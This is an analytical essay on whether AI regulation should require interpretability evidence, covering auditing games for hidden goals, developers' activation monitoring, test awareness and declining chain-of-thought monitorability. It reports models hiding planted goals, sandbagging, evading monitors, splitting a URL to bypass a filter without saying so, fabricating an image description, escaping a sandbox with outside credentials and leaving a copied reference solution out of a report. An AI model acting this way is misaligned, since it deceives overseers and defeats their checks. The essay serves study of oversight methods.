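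Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and outlined legislation built on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit the speed of AI development so that recursive self-improvement never became complete, and it would pace frontier work more generally. None of the principles is specifically about interpretability, although testing or embedded evaluation could include it. Amodei still considers it relevant, writing in the introduction that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption of state law. Without such preemption, a state could still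 try to require interpretability evidence.

The wider American debate that autumn was mostly about measures other than interpretability. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses pauses, security for training systems, independent testing, liability and insurance, but not interpretability. Lorica is wary of new regulation, and he objects to a ban on recursive self-improvement mainly because nobody has given it a clear, enforceable definition. He asks whether it would include a developer using a coding agent to improve its training pipeline. In 2025 Amodei had made much the same complaint about mandatory "AI MRI" tests. By November 2026, Amodei's list for legislation included limits on self-improvement but not the tests.

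## What can interpretability show about a frontier model today?

Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability methods were too undeveloped to mandate. One way to test them is to plant a goal in a model, train the model to hide it, and see whether investigators can find it. Researchers call an investigation into hidden or unwanted goals an alignment audit, and an audit with a planted goal is one form of the auditing games that Hubinger discussed in 2023.

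### Finding a goal that somebody planted

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers, known as reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

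Some of the techniques from that exercise don't examine the model's internals. In user persona sampling, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out information it learned not to reveal as the assistant. Another technique has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. So success in an auditing game doesn't necessarily show that interpretability worked.

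Three teams out of four is encouraging, but the game involved only one model, and people who have learned the answer can't play again with different tools, so it is hard to tell how much any one tool contributed. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) later gave some reason to think that internals matter, because black-box access was not enough in that exercise to identify the models that underperformed on purpose.

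Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built a much larger game and had an AI agent investigate. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation.

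Each behaviour appears in four versions, because the researchers varied both how they planted it and how they taught the model to hide it:

- **Planting:** some models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Others learned from sample conversations that demonstrated it.
- **Hiding:** the researchers collected prompts that made the models confess, then rewrote the confessions to reveal nothing. The weaker training used the rewritten answers as examples to copy. The stronger training also used the original confessions as examples to avoid.

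The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target, with or without an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten captured the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of every model with every set of tools. These are some of the overall results:

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
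|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat plus user persona sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat plus prefilling (choosing the first words of the model's reply), with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat plus any of those three techniques, without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus a steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

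The three best tools are all black-box. Honesty steering made things worse because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. A regulator that received a confession obtained this way would have the same problem.

Other internal methods did better than honesty steering, but only on some targets. On average, five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in hiding. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from sample conversations. On models with the stronger training in hiding, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

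Access to internals clearly helped with the model that opposes AI regulation. In the version that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training to hide it, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing features about AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But two of the assisted black-box tools reached 15. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, while user persona sampling worked nearly every time because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

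These results measure how well an agent investigates with interpretability tools, and the agent often used them badly. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a very good clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator would probably learn more from the same tool outputs.

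In other respects the game is easier than the real task. The researchers planted each behaviour deliberately with a narrow round of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this tends to leave readable traces, while a goal that emerged diffusely might not. Investigators of a real frontier model also wouldn't have ten guesses and an answer key. The hardest models learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training in hiding. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A regulator wouldn't know which of the four versions a real model with a hidden goal would resemble.

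### What Anthropic looks for before a release

Anthropic's system cards allow a comparison of interpretability results on released models over roughly a year. The earliest result comes from the 2025 experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested sometimes made it misbehave.

Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (a deployer's standing instructions to the model), and had limited effects on other evaluations. thezvi adds that the steering made the model mention tests less often but, at least on some measures, had little effect on its unspoken recognition of them. If that is right, the small change in behaviour is hard to interpret, because recognising a test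 may matter little to how the model acts, or the intervention may have left most of the recognition in place.

By June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour were still "modest", but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely.

Over the same months, Anthropic began to use interpretability methods for monitoring as well as one-off experiments. An online set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, describes the tools. One page, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Another page, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that periodically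 sampled training transcripts and checked them for such features.

For Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Software based on Claude grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. A second Claude-based system then examined concerning transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences, and looked for sentences that didn't fit the model's stated reasoning.

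In one test the system prompt forbade direct internet access, and a filter had already rejected the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. Its next command got around the filter by splitting the address into fragments. The model didn't mention this, but the readout at those fragments contained the phrase "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another case somebody had replaced an image with a placeholder. The model described the missing picture in detail, while the readout contained repeated statements that the description was fabricated.

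In a third example, an internal readout could explain a failure that the transcript leaves unexplained. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it stopped after one query. The readout included a reference to an exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic concludes that a mistaken association of this sort partly caused the early stop. This is plausible, but the example includes no experiment that removes the association and checks whether the model keeps searching.

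Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can hallucinate, and that its sentences show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. Both warnings apply to the most alarming example, in which an investigator asked the model to consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything, but the readout included "resist unjust shutdown" and a phrase about weighing sabotage. The whole conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the tool might have produced those phrases whatever the model intended, and the model's behaviour showed no serious resistance. A regulator could not responsibly treat that readout as proof of a hidden goal, but would probably still want the company to report it.

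The probes were also imprecise. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model found the finished reference solution in a code repository's version history and adjusted its work to match. Its final report to the user didn't mention the reference. The probe led Anthropic to a transcript worth reading, but the model's behavior had no obvious connection to boredom.

In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic also measures "grader awareness", the model's reasoning about how an automated grader will score its work. This differs from suspecting a safety test, since a model can expect to be graded on ordinary coding tasks. Anthropic found that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding environments. These findings would be hard to get from transcripts alone when the model doesn't write its reasoning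 down.

### How often a model suspects a test, and whether it matters

The latest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

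Its internal measurements moved in the same direction. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The figure for Mythos Preview in April was about 29%, but *Section 4a*, from the same online notes, describes it as the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. That criterion is looser, so the 29% can't be compared directly with the other figures.

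The 43% figure excludes transcripts in which the model recognised a test but the readouts did not connect that recognition to anything it did, because those score 5 or less. The figure also depends on how a judge interprets the readouts. The judge may conclude that awareness of the test shaped a choice even if nobody has suppressed that awareness to see whether the choice changes.

cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is the number a regulator would need most. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios when it suspects a test and in 9% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test 43% of the time. The evaluation would report a misbehaviour rate of about 5.6%, when the rate in real use, if the model never suspects a test there, is 9%. If the model behaves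 the same way in both cases, the 43% makes no difference to the result. (The 1% and 9% are invented for the example.)

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 and earlier models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the models could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop could mean that the newer model is better behaved, or that it more often guessed it was being watched.

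Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same test-awareness scores, 36% and 35%, but Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. So something other than measured test awareness probably explains most of the difference between those two models, and may explain much of the improvement in Mythos 5.2. This evidence is weaker than an experiment that suppressed awareness in the sandbox, because the awareness scores come from a different set of tests.

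### Has any finding changed a release?

The clearest documented effect is on training. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems revealed by monitoring Mythos 5's activations. It never used the probe scores directly as a training signal, which could have taught the model to satisfy the probes.

Anthropic's release decisions seem to have depended on things other than interpretability. It limited Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners because of the model's capabilities. Its main change in alignment assessment came later that summer, when it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes this change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which had made it less certain. People learned of the problem from the models' behavior. The rating was still "low" when Anthropic released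 Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. For Mythos 5.2, interpretability was one of several sources of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

To approve a release, a developer would ideally show that the model has no dangerous hidden goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, and supports this with four claims:

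1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
2. Experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
3. The particular training processes behind these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
4. The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

None of the four claims establishes "very unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on combining them. Combining them works well if they could fail only for separate reasons. But confidence in the earlier models presumably came in part from earlier alignment assessments, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would weaken both the first claim and the fourth. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts,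 Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low.

Results from auditing games can help estimate how much an unsuccessful search should reassure a regulator. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit then finds nothing. If the audit would find an existing goal 58% of the time, like the best configuration in *AuditBench*, and never raises false alarms, the probability falls to about 4.5%. With the 22.2% success rate from the hardest group of models, it falls only to about 8%. Repeating the audit helps less than one might hope, because tools that missed a goal once will probably miss it again.

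Public evidence from other developers is harder to compare. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a summary of the model's full system card, describes jailbreak tests, alignment evaluations and monitoring of the model's reasoning text, but no findings from its activations. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complains that Google's overview of tests for Gemini 3 Pro was brief and often left out the results. He says that Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5 also withheld some results. When a document omits a test's results, an outsider can't tell from it what the developer learned, whether or not the test involved the model's internals.

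The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the models behind Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Its work on Mythos 5 included studying how well a monitor can use the model's chain of thought.

### Chain of thought is becoming less informative

Reading a model's chain of thought has been the easier alternative to examining its activations. In mid-2025, OpenAI researchers including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper describing this as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

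In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading the model's reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. This is bad news for regulators, because a model that controls its reasoning text well can also keep things out of it.

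When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when instructed to, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

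Part of the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. If the monitor behind those flags relied on chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags because it behaved better or because it wrote down less of its reasoning. Evidence from activations could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI says its results show the importance of alignment auditing techniques that go beyond chain of thought.

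Astra's architecture may make the problem worse in later models. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing it out. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning in Astra itself. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried mainly that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until people could read none of a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industrywide standard for monitorability.

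Anthropic's models show a milder version of the trend. The Mythos 5 card describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than before, with more jargon. Developers can slow the decline by not rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its reasoning, and the Opus 4.5 card mentions that Anthropic had a practice of not training on this text. As reasoning text becomes less informative, regulators have more reason to want internal evidence, but the greater need doesn't improve the methods for producing it. The table gives a rough judgement of how far the evidence supports four claims a developer might want to make.

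| Claim about a model | Best evidence so far | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An audit can find a planted goal | Three of four human teams succeeded in 2025. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs | Moderate, but the best tools in the benchmark were black-box, and success fell sharply on some models |
| The model recognises tests | Probes, readouts and suppression experiments on several Claude models | Fairly strong that recognition occurs, weak on how much it changes behaviour |
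| Internals explain a known failure | Readouts that fit the failure, as when Mythos 5 evaded a URL filter | Useful for finding causes to investigate, weak as proof until an experiment confirms the cause |
| The model has no hidden goal | Anthropic's argument from several sources that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Weak, because a failed search says little when the tools often miss goals that are there |

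## Why do sceptics say the methods are too immature to mandate?

Even Amodei, one of interpretability's strongest advocates, thought in 2025 that a legal duty to test models this way would be premature. Sceptics object that the methods miss things at an unknown rate, that years of research have produced too little, and that an explanation of a model can look convincing and still be wrong. But they were mostly arguing about where researchers should put their effort, and those arguments don't automatically count against making developers report what the methods find.

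### Nobody knows how much the methods miss

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He explained why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity after reading Amodei's.

Nanda used to think that overseers had to look inside a deceptive model, because it could say whatever they wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now thinks this argument applies different standards to the two kinds of evidence, since it is right about the flaws of behavioural tests but assumes that interpretability has none as deep. He points out several that arise even if a model isn't trying to hide anything. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools reconstruct activations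 with errors, so they lose part of what the model computes, and people can misread the rest. Nobody has a true list of a model's concepts to check the results against. Models also seem to contain a "long tail" of odd heuristics and special cases alongside their tidier structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but he isn't sure.

These flaws matter most when a search finds nothing, because the investigators may have missed what was there. Nanda asks whether investigators would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One commenter suggested that 99.9% would be enough, because a developer could then run only the part it understood. Another replied that they knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

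A third commenter was more hopeful about probes, because Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had built one that detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda answered that he would be "shocked" if probes passed 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models, though they might do so in a well-studied domain. By "high reliability" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he has superintelligent systems in mind. He doesn't expect any other current method to meet that standard either. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that neither interpretability nor anything else will be able to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

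A regulator could accept less than a guarantee, but would still need to know roughly how often a method misses. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden goal, and a scan of their internals that wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The scan gives a clean result for 855 of the 900 harmless models. If it catches 80% of the hidden goals, it also gives a clean result for 20 of the 100 dangerous models. So 20 of the 875 models with clean results, or 2.3%, have a hidden goal. In general, if *p* is the chance of a hidden goal before the scan, *c* is the share of hidden goals the scan catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate:

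chance of a hidden goal after a clean scan = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The table gives the result for three catch rates and the chance of a hidden goal if the scan raises an alarm. All the numbers are invented for the example, and every row starts from a 10% chance.

| Share of hidden goals the scan catches | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean scan | Chance after an alarm |
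|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |

A clean scan is informative in every row, but a regulator who doesn't know the catch rate can't tell how informative, because the remaining risk could be 1.2% or more than six times that. Auditing games give catch rates only for goals that researchers planted, and those rates varied a lot with how the researchers planted and hid the goals. Regulators need the catch rate for hidden goals that arise naturally, but nobody has a supply of frontier models with such goals on which to measure it.

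The catch rate matters less when a scan raises an alarm. An alarm from even the weakest scan in the table raises the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 40%. The false-alarm rate matters more. If the weakest scan flagged 20% of harmless models instead of 5%, an alarm would raise the chance only to about 14%. A developer can at least estimate that rate by scanning many models that are probably harmless. Nanda is also more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than about learning much from a failure to find misalignment.

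He still wants developers to use these methods as one of several layers of defence, because a method that misses a lot can still be useful if it fails for different reasons than the others. Suppose a behavioural audit that catches half of all hidden goals, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, finds nothing. The chance of a hidden goal falls from 10% to 5.5%. If an internal scan that catches only 30% also finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.1%, provided that the scan's misses are unrelated to the audit's. If the scan catches only goals that the audit would have caught, it adds no reassurance.

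Behavioural tests also have unknown miss rates. Before release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's staged scenarios, but it took an intervention on the model's internals to show that this result partly depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. A regulator who rejected internal evidence because its miss rate is unknown would have to reject the behavioural result for the same reason. Nanda's complaint about double standards would also apply to a regulator who accepted only the behavioural result.

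Behavioural evidence has an advantage when a regulator must justify a decision. One commenter on Nanda's essay doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without behavioural evidence. A judge can read a transcript in which a model sabotages a task, but would need an expert to explain a probe score, and the developer could hire another expert to disagree.

A different commenter suggested that research so far may make behavioural methods look better than they are. Developers put far more work into making a commercial model sound like a friendly assistant than researchers put into training their test models to hide something. A commercial model might therefore be better at saying the right things, which would make its internals relatively more revealing than in academic experiments. This is speculative, but it could matter for *AuditBench*, where the best tools used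 only the model's outputs.

In 2025, Nanda thought that reading a model's chain of thought was probably a better place to start than interpretability for the first very powerful systems. Several commenters expected that option to disappear as models began to reason in forms people can't read, and it has already become weaker with GPT-6 Astra.

If a law allowed a model to be released once a scan found no hidden goal, the protection would depend on how often the scan misses real hidden goals, which nobody knows. This is a serious objection to making a clean scan a condition of release, but a much weaker one to requiring disclosure, because a developer can report which scan it ran, what it found and how the scan performed on deliberately planted goals without claiming to know how often it misses real ones.

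### Has the research delivered?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are harsher than Nanda. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that the goal of mechanistic interpretability is probably impossible and that its returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent".

Sceptics first argue that in systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, such as large models, useful regularities tend to appear at a higher level than the parts themselves. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person by measuring every neuron. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if so short an explanation captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller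 model. An explanation that leaves things out will tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

The argument about size is convincing against the claim that we can explain everything a model does. But regulators usually have narrower questions, such as whether a model recognised a particular test, and those can have short answers however large the model is. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because a summary of a model's main features would omit a backdoor triggered by one unusual phrase.

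Their second argument is the field's record, which they present as a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- **Feature visualisation**, from 2015, looked for the images that most activate a single neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to respond to whiskers, for example, but many respond to several unrelated things.
- **Neurons in BERT**, an early language model, seemed to have clear meanings when researchers read the sentences that activated them most. In 2021 researchers tried a different set of texts, and the pattern for one such neuron vanished.
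- **Circuit analysis of Chinchilla**, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took months of intensive work in 2023. It found components that seemed to handle one specific task, but they did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Their last example is the sparse autoencoder, and the evidence comes from people who had put a lot of work into the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team as Nanda, published a set of negative results in March 2025. They had noticed that researchers judged sparse autoencoders mostly by how well they rebuilt a model's activations, which doesn't show whether they are useful. So they compared the method with a simpler one on a practical task.

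The researchers trained their classifiers to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, on about 4,000 prompts. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Then they tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

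The simple method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier that used the single best feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to cope better with new situations, because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

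They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe did only 0.0018 worse on familiar prompts but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder seems to have discarded some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in a new setting. Additional training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the autoencoder classifiers and the linear probe.

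The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the researchers had used one to find flaws in their data. They noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got results similar to those of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, including on tasks like spotting faulty data, where sparse autoencoders had looked promising.

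After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though it didn't call them useless. Harmful intent is only one task, and Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure, including that the model may not represent it as a single concept.

The linear probe also reads activations, so this isn't a defeat for looking inside models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a "big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend a method that uses a model's internals, representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplifies or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge of its rivals, but the probes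 and steering vectors in Anthropic's system cards work at much the same level. Most of Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique would not apply to a rule that required interpretability evidence without requiring circuits or features.

A probe, however, needs labelled examples. DeepMind had thousands of prompts that people had sorted into harmful and harmless, but nobody has thousands of verified examples of a frontier model concealing a goal of its own. Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says they are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but do worse than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. A regulator could therefore much more easily justify using them to decide what to investigate next than to approve a release.

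### Convincing explanations of nothing

A method that reveals what a model has learned should give different results for a model that has learned nothing. Researchers can check this by replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers and running the method again. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In a 2020 paper described by AI Frontiers, the maps barely changed after researchers randomised layers of the model. The maps had looked convincing because they highlighted what a person would have considered important.

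Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model. One version was the normal trained model, and others had random weights, either from the start of training or newly drawn on the same scale as the trained weights. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, so that nothing in its activations could correspond consistently to the text.

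The researchers then scored the features in the usual automated way. They picked 100 features from each autoencoder, and a large language model wrote an explanation of each one from the texts that activated it. They then gave the language model new examples with certain words marked and had it judge, using only the explanation, which examples had the right words marked, which is easy if the explanation is good.

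For the largest model tested, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one, and only the noise control scored close to chance. So a developer could present thousands of readable features with high scores, and the scores alone wouldn't show that any of them reflected something the model had learned.

Heap and colleagues found a likely reason when they looked at what the features responded to. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one particular word or a few, which is easy to explain and therefore scores well. Language has a lot of structure before any model processes it, and a random network may pass some of that structure along. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. The standard score does not reflect this difference. The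 scores also separated trained from random models more clearly in the smallest models, which limits their use in regulating the largest.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either the directions its features stood for or the pattern of when those features were active, so that it could no longer learn that part from the data. The crippled versions did nearly as well as the normal ones:

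| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well explanations of its features score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through its features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying for a regulator. Changing a feature and watching the behaviour change is usually stronger evidence than a plausible label, but here it didn't separate real features from partly random ones either. The result doesn't discredit every intervention. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it also tried random features, which had no such effect. These studies suggest that this kind of comparison is needed.

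Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew the true features in advance. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A developer that reported only the 71% would give the impression that its autoencoder had found most of the features. Artificial data may be harder or easier for an autoencoder than a real model's activations, so the 7–9% isn't a reliable estimate for frontier models, where nobody knows the true features.

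Smith and colleagues think sparse autoencoders clearly capture more structure than chance would produce, and one helped an AI investigator in *AuditBench* find a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation. But a good score is not enough to infer that an explanation is true. This is a problem for rules that require disclosure as well as for rules that set a pass mark, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could reassure people more than no explanation would. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing the same scores for a randomised comparison, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their random baselines as a protocol that other researchers can reuse.

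### What DeepMind's pragmatic turn means for a legal standard

Around the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and was disappointed by its own progress and everyone else's. Most existing techniques were also poorly suited to how models are now used. They were mostly designed to analyse the computation behind a single token, but a model may now write a long chain of reasoning, call tools and respond to the results.

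Google DeepMind's interpretability team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and picks a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that should track progress on the problem. It tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the most effective intervention came from one pair of contrasting sentences. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the research behind them. The team says that interpretability researchers "were able to fix" a broken evaluation, but this overstates the result, because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests.

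In a companion post, Google DeepMind says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but poor at giving complete or precise explanations. The team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration" and avoids goals that need high-confidence explanations, such as proving beyond reasonable doubt that a model is aligned.

Suppose a model inserts a security vulnerability into code that monitors AI systems. It might be scheming against its developers or it might be confused, and the two call for very different responses. Investigators can test competing explanations of the incident without understanding the rest of the model, by changing the prompt or the activations and seeing which explanation predicts what the model does. The team hopes this work can produce evidence rigorous enough to justify serious action, so it is more optimistic than the commenter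 who doubted that internal evidence could persuade anyone.

A law that followed this reasoning would ask developers to investigate serious incidents with the best methods available, including those that examine a model's internals, and to report their findings. It would not make release conditional on proof that a model has no hidden goals, because one of the field's leading teams has stopped trying to produce such proof. Anthropic's use of interpretability in 2026 mostly fits the investigative approach. When Claude Mythos 5 got around a web filter, for example, researchers used internal readouts to examine the incident.

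DeepMind's experience also supports Hubinger's view that a rule should be neutral about methods. A legislature that consulted experts in early 2024 might reasonably have written sparse autoencoders into law, when they were the most exciting tool in the field. By March 2025 a much simpler probe had outperformed them at detecting harmful requests, but the law would still have required the autoencoders.

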